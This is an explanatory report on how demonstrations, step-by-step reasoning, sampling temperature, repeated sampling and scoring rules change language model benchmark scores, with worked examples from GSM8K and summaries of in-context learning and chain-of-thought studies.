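# How demonstrations, step-by-step reasoning, sampling temperature and repeated sampling change language model evaluation scores

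## How an evaluation turns a model into a score

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. An evaluation runs the model on the questions, grades its answers and computes a score, usually the percentage of correct answers. Developers publish these scores when they release a model. Companies and governments rely on them to decide what a model is suitable for, or how dangerous it might be.

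A model's score also depends on choices the evaluator makes, such as how to word the questions, whether to show the model a few solved ones first, whether to let it reason before answering, how much randomness to allow and how many tries to give it. An *elicitation setting* is any choice, other than the model and the questions, that affects which answer the evaluator obtains and scores. One model can therefore earn several different scores on the same questions without anyone having made a mistake. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI can do, calls a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation "really just a claim about a testing configuration". That is a little strong, since no setting will get correct arithmetic from a model that can't do arithmetic.

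### Tokens and kinds of model

Models read and write text in *tokens*, chunks that may be a whole word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes how developers first train a network to predict masked or future words across a huge amount of text, with no particular task in mind. The models in this report are trained to predict the next token.

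This first stage produces a *base model*, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given a bare arithmetic problem, it may solve it or write four more, because worksheets list problems one after another. An *instruction-tuned model* has been trained further on examples of instructions and good responses, and often then on human preferences, so it normally answers questions.

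A *reasoning model* has had another kind of training, which leads it to produce a long *chain of thought* by itself. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Ordinary instruction-tuned models will also write one if the prompt asks for it or shows how. In *direct answering*, a model states its answer without writing out any reasoning first. Providers of reasoning models usually offer a setting, most often called *reasoning effort*, that controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

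### One question, from prompt to score

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced a benchmark called GSM8K: about 8,500 grade school word problems, written by people, each taking between two and eight steps of simple arithmetic. It is far too easy for today's leading models, which makes it a good place to watch the machinery. One of its problems concerns a woman named Janet whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make a day? (Nine eggs, so $18.)

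The evaluator must first turn this into a prompt. In Inspect Evals' *GSM8K*, a version of the benchmark for the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the prompt starts by telling the model to solve the problem step by step and to finish with a line that starts "ANSWER:". The problem comes next, followed by a reminder about the last line and the word "Reasoning:". The evaluator has already made one large choice by asking for a chain of thought.

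The evaluator can also put *m* solved examples, called *demonstrations* or *shots*, in the prompt before the question. With *m* = 0, the evaluation is *zero-shot*. Inspect Evals uses ten demonstrations by default and picks them at random with a fixed seed, so that other users get the same ten. Demonstrations matter most for base models. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model may struggle to infer its task from a short prompt, and that solved examples make the task clear.

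Instruction-tuned models expect a conversation, so evaluators usually format the demonstrations as one. The guide to *chat templates* in lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source library for running benchmarks, describes how the software presents each demonstration as a user's message followed by an assistant's reply. The prompt then reads as if the model had already answered several questions correctly. The evaluator can switch this off and put all the demonstrations in a single user message.

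The model takes the whole prompt and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. In an invented example, the completion so far ends in "16 − 3 − 4 =", and the model gives 9 a probability of 0.97, with the remaining 0.03 spread over 8, 10 and all other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model on the longer text to get probabilities for the next token. This repeats until the model produces a stop marker or the completion reaches a length limit. If the software picks 8 instead of 9, the mistake carries through to the final answer unless the model later corrects it.

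Before picking each token, the software divides the token scores by the *temperature*, written T, and converts the results into probabilities. Higher temperatures shift probability to less likely tokens, and T = 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Because division by zero is undefined, T = 0 instead refers to *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable next token and in theory gives the same text every time. The evaluator may also use a *truncation sampler*, a rule such as top-p or min-p that discards unlikely tokens before one is drawn.

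A *completion* is one text that the model generates in reply to a prompt. At any temperature above zero, the model may generate different completions for the same prompt, so evaluators often draw several, and *n* is the number drawn per question. A *run* is one pass over the whole benchmark with one completion per question.

The software then finds the final answer in the completion so that it can grade it, a step called *answer extraction*. For the duck problem, it looks for the "ANSWER:" line, compares what follows with 18, and ignores the rest of the completion. Cobbe and colleagues, who graded only final answers, noted that some solutions pass even though they reach the right number by bad reasoning.

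A correct answer can also be scored as wrong. A completion may reason correctly and end with "so Janet makes eighteen dollars a day", but never produce the required line. AISI's *Scoring Policy* for its Inspect software counts that completion as incorrect and includes it in the average as a zero. Even "$18" in the right place can fail an exact comparison with "18" unless the evaluator sets the software to ignore dollar signs, an option described in lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring & Metrics* guide.

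Evaluators often use a *judge*, a language model that grades another model's completions, when a simple comparison can't grade the output, as with an essay or a piece of advice. If Inspect can't read a judge's verdict, it leaves that question out of the average instead of counting it as wrong. A model with one right answer, one wrong answer and one unreadable verdict therefore scores 50%. If the model's third answer had been unreadable instead, it would have counted as wrong and the score would have been 33%.

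Suppose n = 5 and the completions of the duck problem end in 18, 18, 26, 24 and 9. The 26 comes from leaving out the muffins, the 24 from leaving out breakfast, and the 9 is the number of eggs sold. The evaluator still has to reduce these answers to one number for the question before averaging over all the questions, and there are many ways to do it.

| What the evaluator does with the five completions | Score for this question |
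|---|---|
| Keeps the first and ignores the others | 1 |
| Averages the five grades | 0.4 |
| Grades the most frequent answer, which is 18 | 1 |
| Takes the most frequent grade, which is "incorrect" | 0 |
| Counts the question as solved if at least one is right | 1 |
| Counts the question as solved only if all five are right | 0 |

Averaging the grades estimates *single-attempt accuracy*, or *pass@1*, which is the chance that one completion is correct, averaged over the questions. Keeping only the first completion estimates the same thing more noisily. The metric *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k completions is correct, and *all-k accuracy*, or *pass^k*, is the chance that all k are correct. A *majority vote* takes the most frequent final answer among several completions as the model's answer.

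A majority vote is easy to confuse with the row below it in the table. The "mode" option in AISI's *Scoring Metrics* takes the most common *grade*, so three different wrong answers outweigh two matching right ones. To vote on the answers themselves, the software has to take the vote before grading, which is how lm-evaluation-harness implements it. By default, Inspect averages over the completions, while lm-evaluation-harness scores only the first. If a user requests 64 completions from lm-evaluation-harness and changes nothing else, the last 63 don't affect the score.

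These choices also depend on one another. Cobbe and colleagues used T = 0 when they allowed one guess per problem and T = 0.7 when they allowed a hundred, because each value had worked best for that number of guesses. At T = 0, the model would have given the same answer all hundred times.

### Multiple choice, with and without sampling

Checking whether two numbers match is easy, but most answers aren't numbers. People can express one idea in many different ways, and the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being evaluated. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. Multiple choice avoids it by fixing the possible answers in advance. Suppose the duck problem came with four options: $9, $18, $24 and $26.

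One way to score it is to have the model write a completion, with or without reasoning, and have the software extract the chosen option and grade it, as already described. Temperature, n and the extraction rule affect the score as before.

The other way is *likelihood scoring*, in which the model writes nothing at all. The evaluator takes the prompt *x*, attaches one of the options *a* to the end of it, and reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of that option. Adding up the logarithms gives the option's total:

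$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Here *L* is the number of tokens in the option and *a<sub>i</sub>* is its *i*-th token. The evaluator computes this total for all four options and takes the one with the highest total as the model's answer. The evaluator samples no tokens, so T and n have no effect. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *entry points* documentation, the library ignores generation settings on tasks of this kind. The number of demonstrations still matters, because demonstrations are part of *x*.

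Likelihood scoring has fiddly choices of its own. Qian and colleagues distinguish three ways to present the question:

- In the *cloze* form the prompt contains only the question, and the model scores each full answer text without seeing the alternatives.
- In the *lettered* form the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the model scores only the letters. It has to understand the format as well as the question.
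- In the *hybrid* form the prompt lists the options without letters, and the model scores the full texts.

When an evaluation scores the full text of each option, short options have an advantage, because each extra token can only lower the total log-probability. For example, an option of two tokens with probability 0.5 each has a probability of 0.25, while an option of four tokens with probability 0.6 each has a probability of only 0.13. The short option wins even though each token of the long one is more likely. Many evaluators therefore divide the total by the option's length in tokens, characters or bytes, which can change which option wins. Another correction subtracts the log-probability that the option would have without the question, so that a phrase doesn't win merely for being common. As Biderman and colleagues complain, papers often leave out such details.

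In this plain form, likelihood scoring also rules out a chain of thought, because each option directly follows the question. The method therefore measures direct answering, even if the evaluator didn't intend that. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers don't expose. It remains useful for base models and for developers tracking a model during training. For a reasoning model behind a commercial interface, the evaluator will normally have to grade generated answers.

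### What the score is for

The right value for each of these settings depends on the purpose of the evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency's January 2026 notice of draft guidance, puts defining the objective before running anything. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best practice guide from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, follows the same order because the purpose "shapes every decision that follows". Roughly speaking, an evaluator may want to know how a model typically behaves, the most it can do, or the worst it may do.

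To measure typical behaviour, an evaluation should use the settings that users get. If people type a question with no solved examples, at the provider's usual temperature and reasoning effort, and read the first reply, the evaluation should do the same and average the grades. Drawing more completions is useful only for making the average steadier. Greedy decoding is a doubtful substitute for sampling because it picks the most probable token at each step, and users whose replies are sampled will often see different text.

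An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do has reason to change almost every part of the test setup. AISI tests for dangerous capabilities, and its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* focuses on models "at the upper limit of their abilities" because a skilled or malicious user may get more out of a model than a simple query reveals. The techniques it lists include better prompts, outside tools, and drawing several completions and choosing the best. Increasing reasoning effort serves the same purpose. Choosing the best completion requires someone to recognise it. An evaluator with the answer key can always do this, but a person with a new problem may not be able to, so pass@k can credit a model with successes that nobody could have identified in practice.

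An average hides the worst a model may do. A model that answers a thousand requests safely and one disastrously has an excellent mean score. NAAIMES therefore recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. To assess risk, the evaluator needs many completions per prompt and has to look at the bad ones individually.

Evaluators also often care less about what a model can do than about what it tends to do, which researchers call its *propensity*. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) distinguishes the two. More of a capability should always help with a task that needs it, whereas a propensity such as caution can have an ideal range, with problems above and below it. The paper also criticises the habit of summarising propensities in a single number, since that number depends on which situations the test included.

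The same formula, "at least one of k completions", describes the most a model can do on a maths problem and the worst it may do when asked for help with a weapon. For comparisons between models, NAAIMES holds that grading should always be identical, but it allows prompts and generation settings to differ when the aim is to see each model at its best, because a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what that model could have done with a better one.

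## How the number of demonstrations changes accuracy

Adding demonstrations to a prompt can greatly raise a model's accuracy, an effect called *in-context learning*. The demonstrations give the model more text to continue from but don't change its parameters, so any gain disappears when the prompt is removed. Their effect on the score therefore depends on what the model lacked with no demonstrations (m = 0).

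### What demonstrations can supply

Demonstrations sometimes raise accuracy by showing the model what the task is. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested thirteen models that take images as well as text. In one test, each image showed several coloured shapes and the question was "What color is the target shape?" The target was always the circle, but the question didn't say so. Qwen3-VL 32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, scored 52.5% without demonstrations and averaged 84.5% with 16. When the question named the shape, the model scored 100% without demonstrations. It could already identify the colours, so the demonstrations added 32 points by showing which shape was the target.

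Demonstrations also show which answers are allowed and how often each one occurs. If a sentiment test accepts only "positive" and "negative", a few examples show the model which words to use, which makes its replies easier to read with software. But if seven of the eight examples are positive, the model may lean towards "positive" whenever it is unsure. This helps on a test with the same proportions but hurts on a balanced one. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues used an equal number of demonstrations for each answer where the numbers allowed.

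Less often, demonstrations supply knowledge the model lacks. *Using (Not so) Large Language Models for Generating Simulation Models* (Kreikemeyer, Jankowski and colleagues, 2025) tested models on translating English descriptions of changing populations into a small formal language, in which "B decays with rate 4.2" becomes `B -> @ 4.2;`. The standing instructions told the model to follow the example syntax but didn't describe it, so the model had to learn the notation from the demonstrations. With five demonstrations, OpenAI's GPT-4o translated 86% of the test descriptions correctly. It got 95% right in ecology and epidemiology but only 68% in systems biology, probably because just one of the five examples came from that field.

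Demonstrations can also change how a model approaches a task it already understands. Given an edited photo of a peacock with three legs, a model will often answer "two", since that is how many legs peacocks have. Wang and colleagues built five tasks around such conflicts between an image and what a model expects. With 16 demonstrations, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 percentage points on images that contradicted expectations and only 2.9 on ordinary ones. This gap suggests that the demonstrations did more than teach the answer format, which should have helped with both kinds of image. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the unexpected images and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones, so the overall gain depends on the proportion of unexpected images in the test.

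They also varied what the demonstrations showed while keeping the final question about animal legs. These are the results for Qwen3-VL 32B:

| Content of the 16 demonstrations | Accuracy at counting legs |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 32.1% |
| Counting legs, with the usual images | 54.4% |
| Counting legs, with every image blank | 28.4% |
| Counting simple shapes | 43.5% |
| Naming the colours of animals | 34.6% |
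| Naming the colours of simple shapes | 20.2% |
| Naming the shapes of traffic signs | 25.2% |

Making the prompt longer clearly did not help by itself, and examples of the wrong task mostly lowered accuracy. But examples of counting shapes helped about half as much as examples of counting legs, even though the pictures were unrelated to animals.

One further experiment suggests that the model was using an existing ability to count rather than learning to count from the demonstrations. When the researchers hid the parts of the image that the model associated with the kind of animal, accuracy rose from 32.1% to 46.3% without any demonstrations. Hiding the same number of random parts instead lowered it to 28.2%. Demonstrations didn't reliably help where the ability was weak to begin with. On images of 8 to 16 plain shapes, they improved accuracy for some totals and reduced it for others, such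 as 10 and 15.

### GPT-3, random labels and many-shot prompting

Testing models this way spread with GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports its scores with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 76.2% with no demonstrations to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with several.

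In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether models learn from the answers in demonstrations by replacing them with answers chosen at random from the allowed set. Across 12 models, on classification and multiple-choice tasks, accuracy usually fell by no more than about five points. The demonstrations still helped by showing the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the layout.

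Later work limited that finding to models that make little use of the demonstrations' answers. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reversed the labels, so that "positive" meant negative, and found that large models could follow the reversal while small ones mostly kept to the usual meaning. Wang and colleagues found a similar split in 2026 when they shuffled the answers of 32 demonstrations on simple images. Qwen3-VL 2B scored 63.4%, compared with 63.7% zero-shot, while the 235-billion-parameter version dropped from 81.1% to 57.5%. The small model's stable score suggests that it wasn't using the answers much. An evaluator who relies on the 2022 result to excuse careless labeling therefore risks lowering a capable model's score.

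Prompts could also be much longer. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens, whereas Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in a million. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) used the longer prompts to give hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. Scores rose further on many tasks, including translation into languages with little training text, where each extra sentence pair can contain words the model could not already translate. With enough examples, the model could also follow reversed labels that it had struggled with when given few demonstrations. On some tasks, however, scores fell once the number of demonstrations passed a certain point.

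### Measured curves

Kreikemeyer and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose with the number of demonstrations for all three models they tested, but the gains tailed off after 20 to 30. They measured accuracy on 200 descriptions with 0, 1, 5 and 10 demonstrations, then in steps of ten up to 70. They used greedy decoding and counted an answer as correct only if every reaction in it matched. GPT-4o eventually reached 99%, while Mistral 7B was about half as accurate as the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B.

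Accuracy flattened because the later examples largely repeated constructions that had already appeared. The examples followed the order of a randomly generated list, and the first few didn't include every construction in the language. By the twentieth or thirtieth example, most constructions had appeared. Accuracy would probably have flattened sooner with a list that covered the constructions in fewer examples.

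Accuracy plateaus earlier on classification tasks. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, averaged accuracy over many sets and orders of demonstrations on eight datasets, which covered tasks such as judging sentiment and deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. Most of the improvement came within the first eight demonstrations. These tasks have only two or three possible answers, so further demonstrations add little.

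Some curves never rise at all. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, gave eight open models short ambiguous phrases with a hint. After "She deposited money at the", for instance, the hint mentioned a muddy shore, and the right choice was "river bank". They tried m = 0, 1, 5 and 10, with demonstrations that showed only the answer format:

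- Mistral-7B went from 0.80 with no demonstrations to 0.91 with ten.
- Qwen-14B went from 0.66 to 0.76.
- LLaMA-8B also improved.
- Qwen-0.5B and LLaMA-3B scored 0.48 at every m, exactly what a model would get by always choosing option A.
- The other three stayed level or declined.

A flat line can therefore mean that a model can already do the task without examples or that it can't do it even with them. The rises are also less reliable than they look, because the 100 prompts consisted of 20 distinct items, each repeated five times. Mistral's eleven-point gain is thus worth about two items. On the study's other task, continuing a sequence of symbols, most models improved with demonstrations. But those demonstrations came from the same file as the test questions, so a prompt could already contain the answer to its test question.

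Wang and colleagues tested 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations, with ten fixed sets for each combination of task, setting and nonzero number of demonstrations. On the main image tests, all five models of around 30 billion parameters did better with 16 demonstrations than with none. Gains ranged from 9.7 points for Qwen3-VL 32B to 30.3 for Qwen3.5 27B, which scored only 44.1% without demonstrations. The larger Qwen3-VL models were still improving between 16 and 32 demonstrations.

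Qwen3.5 4B, by contrast, became less accurate with demonstrations. On the easy task of naming a shape's colour, it scored 100% without demonstrations and averaged 58.2% with 16, with a standard deviation of 45 points across the ten sets of demonstrations. That is close to the largest spread possible for scores between 0 and 100 with that average, so the model must have scored near 100% with some sets and near zero with others. The researchers suggest that the long prompts, which could exceed 100,000 tokens with 16 or 32 images, may have overwhelmed it. Their software also marked any reply without curly brackets as wrong, so some of the drop could be due to formatting errors.

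The number of demonstrations at which accuracy levels off depends on how much the next example adds to the earlier ones and on whether the model can still use them all, so there is no standard number.

### Why one example can be worse than none

GPT-3's drop in accuracy on LAMBADA fits a wider pattern. Schoch and Ji compared zero-shot accuracy with accuracy after a single demonstration, drawing up to 100 demonstrations for each model and dataset. For nearly every combination of model and dataset, some demonstrations raised accuracy substantially and others lowered it. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the same model could score well above or well below its zero-shot accuracy depending on the demonstration.

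This contradicted earlier advice that even one randomly labelled example beats none. The paper doesn't establish what makes an example harmful, but a plausible reason is that a single demonstration shows only one label, and a model that takes it as a guide to what answers look like may favour that label. A task with six possible answers can't have balanced demonstrations until m = 6, which makes accuracy at small m suspect in any such curve.

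A single example also doesn't show which of its features matter. If the one film review in the prompt is long, sarcastic and negative, the test could be about films, sarcasm or sentiment. A second, quite different review would remove much of that ambiguity. Brown and colleagues similarly guessed that models needed several examples to recognise the fill-in-the-blank pattern in LAMBADA.

The effect of a demonstration also depends on the model and its instructions. An instruction-tuned model with clear instructions may already have all the information the example provides, in which case the example cannot improve accuracy and may reduce it.

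### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

So far the harmful examples were mislabelled, off-topic or too few. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, showed that a large set of on-topic, correctly labelled examples can do damage as well. They distinguish whether a demonstration is correct from whether it is useful. It is correct if its answer is right for its question. Its usefulness is the change in the error rate *R* when the evaluator removes demonstration *i* from the set *D*:

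$$\Delta R = R(D \setminus i) - R(D)$$

If errors go up without the example, it was helping. If they go down, it was hurting, however correct it may be.

The main experiment used SST-2, a sentiment test on film reviews, always with m = 32. The researchers replaced 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the demonstrations with edited versions, so the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. An edit might turn "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" into "I can't say...", with the label changed from positive to negative so that the example remained correct. Each figure is an average over 100 random draws at T = 0, and every example repeated the instruction to answer only "positive" or "negative".

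| Model | m = 0 | 32 original | 16 of 32 edited | All 32 edited | All 32 neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 96.6% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

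The last column is a control in which statements such as "The sun rises in the east" replaced the reviews. These irrelevant statements did less harm than the edited examples, which were relevant and correctly labelled, so the edited examples were doing more than failing to convey the task. The researchers think that 32 negated sentences led the smaller models to treat reversal as part of the rule and apply it to ordinary reviews.

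If so, the edited examples should help when the test sentences are edited in the same way. For many models they did, while the original examples lowered accuracy. On edited test sentences, Qwen2.5-32B scored 79.1% with no demonstrations, 37.3% with 32 original ones and 99.2% with 32 edited ones. The 37.3% is worse than guessing, since there were only two possible answers. Two of the smallest models don't fit the explanation. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, fell from 58.2% without demonstrations to 39.2% with original ones and 15.8% with edited ones, so it did not learn how to read a negation from the edited examples, even though they matched the test.

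On the other two tasks, the demonstrations included worked reasoning, and the edits left the answers unchanged. For ProverQA, a logic benchmark, the researchers added distracting facts to eight examples and shuffled the premises. On the hard questions, editing all eight lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below its zero-shot score of 53.0%. The paper reports this 5.9-point drop as 10.2%, which is relative to the starting score. Most models still did better on the hard questions with eight distracting examples than with none. Qwen2.5-14B, for instance, scored 56.5% with no demonstrations, 74.5% with the original eight and 67.6% with the edited eight. On the easy questions, the edits made almost no difference.

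Adding irrelevant numbers to 16 maths word problem examples lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on complex problems from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions held steady. On simple problems, the 70-billion version lost 6.4 points and the 13-billion version lost nothing, so larger models are not always less affected.

The formal account in the paper treats the prompt as a mixture of original and edited evidence. If the model gives demonstration *i* a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, and the weights sum to one, the edited share of the evidence is

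$$q = \sum_{i \in \text{edited}} w_i$$

With equal weights, *q* is the fraction of examples edited. If the model weights the last examples more heavily, edits near the question count for more. Llama-2-7B behaved that way. With 28 of the 32 examples edited, it scored 58.1% when the edited ones came last and 72.9% when they were in random positions. But Llama-3.1-8B did worst when the edited examples came first, so the bias towards recent examples isn't general. The paper also gives two different averages for Llama-2-7B with 24 randomly placed edits, 88.2% and 80.3%, so it is unwise to draw conclusions about modest position effects. Nobody measured the weights directly, and the researchers call the account an abstraction.

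These stress tests don't estimate the typical loss, because ordinary benchmarks don't fill their prompts with 32 negated sentences. Demonstrations should resemble the test questions, because correct examples from an easier, cleaner or differently worded source may not help. Even well-matched demonstrations can be of little use to a strong model. On the hard logic questions, Gemma-4-31B scored 87.3% with no demonstrations and 85.9% with eight unedited ones.

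### Choice and order at a fixed m

Eight-shot accuracy can depend on which eight examples the prompt contains and on their order. From a pool of only 20 examples, an evaluator can choose and order eight in about five billion ways, each giving a different prompt. A published score normally comes from just one of these prompts.

Order matters even when the examples stay the same. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that some orders of a small set gave nearly state-of-the-art accuracy while others were close to guessing. For a random set *S* of *m* demonstrations in a random order π, the variance of the accuracy *A* splits into two parts:

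$$\operatorname{Var}(A) = \operatorname{Var}_S\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[A \mid S]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S\big(\operatorname{Var}_\pi[A \mid S]\big)$$

The first term on the right-hand side of the equation measures how much average accuracy differs between sets of demonstrations, and the second measures how much accuracy varies with the order of demonstrations within a set. Reshuffling one set many times gives information only about the effect of order.

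Schoch and Ji designed their study to average over both the choice of examples and their order. They drew 20 examples at random and shuffled them into 20 orders. For each order, they measured accuracy with the first example, then the first two, and so on up to all 20. They repeated this with five different draws, for eight models of up to 13 billion parameters. This is a *Monte Carlo* method, which estimates an average from random samples because there are too many possibilities to try them all.

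The smooth plateau near eight examples appeared only in accuracy averaged over many prompts. Along a single order of examples, accuracy fluctuated all the way to m = 20, and the best result could come at any m from 1 to 20. An evaluator with one prompt therefore can't count on seeing the plateau.

Using Llama 2 13B on one dataset, Schoch and Ji built prompts from the six examples associated with the highest average accuracy. These prompts were much less sensitive to order, but beyond m = 1 they were less accurate than prompts built from random examples. Prompts built from the six lowest-scoring examples stayed around zero-shot accuracy. This suggests that, at least in this setting, choosing examples that make a prompt less sensitive to order does not necessarily make it more accurate.

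Newer models can still be sensitive to which demonstrations they are given. In the leg-counting test, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL 32B scored 33.0% with no demonstrations and averaged 53.7% with 16, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points across sets of 16. A set one standard deviation below the average would suggest a gain of about 6 points, and a set one standard deviation above it would suggest about 35. A little of that spread comes from random sampling of the replies, which Qiu and colleagues avoided by using a temperature of 0. With eight unedited demonstrations on medium logic questions, their standard deviation over five random runs was 6.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.7 for Gemma-4-31B.

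A fixed random seed, like the one Inspect Evals uses to pick its ten GSM8K examples, makes a score repeatable, but the chosen examples may still be atypical. If they suit one model better than another, everyone who runs the benchmark gets the same misleading comparison.

### How to measure a curve

A reliable curve needs several sets of demonstrations at each m, drawn from a pool that excludes the test questions. The sets can be *nested*, as in Schoch and Ji's design, where the set for m = 9 keeps the previous eight examples and adds one. Neighbouring points then share most of their examples, which makes it easier to see the effect of the added one. But one unlucky set can lower a whole curve, so the evaluator has to repeat the measurements with new sets. Drawing fresh examples at every m avoids this problem but gives a more jagged line for the same number of draws.

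How many draws are enough depends on the spread. If *s* is the standard deviation across independent draws, the standard error of an average over *d* draws is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For the leg-counting result, ten draws with a standard deviation of 14.6 points give a standard error of about 4.6 points. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take around 53 draws. A model with a standard deviation of 0.7 needs very few. It makes sense to start with a handful of draws and add more where the spread is large. When comparing models, the evaluator should use the same draws for all of them, so that none gets an easier set.

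Each allowed answer should appear equally often in the demonstrations where possible, which is simplest when m is a multiple of the number of answers. The demonstrations should then be in random order, because otherwise the last few may all share a label. For tasks without fixed answers, the demonstrations should cover the main types of question, as the gap between GPT-4o's ecology and systems biology scores shows.

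The model's context window also limits the number of demonstrations. In the formal-language study, 70 demonstrations came to 9,279 tokens, but Mistral 7B could take only 8,192, and the prompt passed that limit at about 60 demonstrations. If software trims a prompt to make it fit, the model may receive fewer demonstrations than the chart shows, or the prompt may lose its instructions. An evaluator should count the tokens before running anything and end the curve at the largest number of demonstrations that fits.

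A search for the best m should use different questions from the final test, because individual curves fluctuate so much that the highest of 20 points will often be highest by chance.

Kreikemeyer and colleagues used the same instructions for every number of demonstrations, m. This is normally good practice, but at m = 0 the instructions referred to example syntax that wasn't there. A low zero-shot score could therefore mean that the model was unable to translate or only that it hadn't seen the notation. Adding a written description of the notation to every prompt would separate these two explanations, and the curve would then show what examples add beyond a clear description.

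## Answering directly or reasoning first

Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers can change its score a great deal, even without demonstrations. On arithmetic word problems, a chain of thought can take a model from failing most problems to solving most of them. On many other questions it makes little difference, and on some it lowers accuracy.

### Why written steps help, and why they can hurt

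A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. To state Janet's income from her duck eggs straight away, it must subtract the eggs she eats and bakes with and double the rest within the computation for a token or two. If it writes "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" first, it can read the 9 when producing later tokens and only has to double it. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) calls each such token "a kind of recurrent state", meaning a place to keep a result for later.

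Transformers, the networks behind nearly all language models, pass their input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations they can do one after another. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) formalizes this argument. It proves that a transformer of fixed depth that writes *T* intermediate steps can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* logic gates can solve. Without those steps, it can solve only a much narrower class of problems. The theorem concerns what a suitably built network could compute, so it doesn't guarantee that a trained model will use its steps well. Direct evidence that models store values in these steps is more limited. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found it in one small model on two artificial tasks.

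Mistakes also carry forward from one step to the next. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time when it answers directly. If it can split the problem into four steps and gets each right 95% of the time, it succeeds 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time. With forty smaller steps at 99% each, it succeeds only 67% of the time. These numbers are invented and assume that the model never catches its own errors, which real models sometimes do. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises research by Wu and colleagues that gives a similar explanation for why measured accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and why the best length gets shorter as models become more capable.

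Reasoning can also lead a model to abandon a correct first answer. *BrainBench* (2026), which tests models on commonsense puzzles, found that extended thinking helped when the literal reading of a question was misleading and the model had to consider the social context. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the first answer was sometimes right.

### Where the gains are

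The technique became popular in 2022 with *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Wei, Wang and colleagues. Adding worked reasoning to the demonstrations more than doubled the GSM8K accuracy of the largest models they tested. Models well below 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than when they answered directly.

Two of their controls help explain why it works. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, which gave it extra tokens without any reasoning in them. In the other, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both scored about the same as direct answering, so the gain depended on writing meaningful steps before the answer.

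In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the demonstrations and started the model's reply with "Let's think step by step". The phrase raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, but lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, which asks multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

One gain in their results was probably just an effect of formatting. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions, so guessing would score about 50%, but direct answering scored only 12.7% with one wording of the request for an answer. The software presumably failed to find a "yes" or "no" in most completions. With the plainer wording "The answer is", direct answering scored 54.3%. Chain-of-thought answers scored 54.8% with the first wording, a gain of 42 points, and 52.3% with the second, a loss of two.

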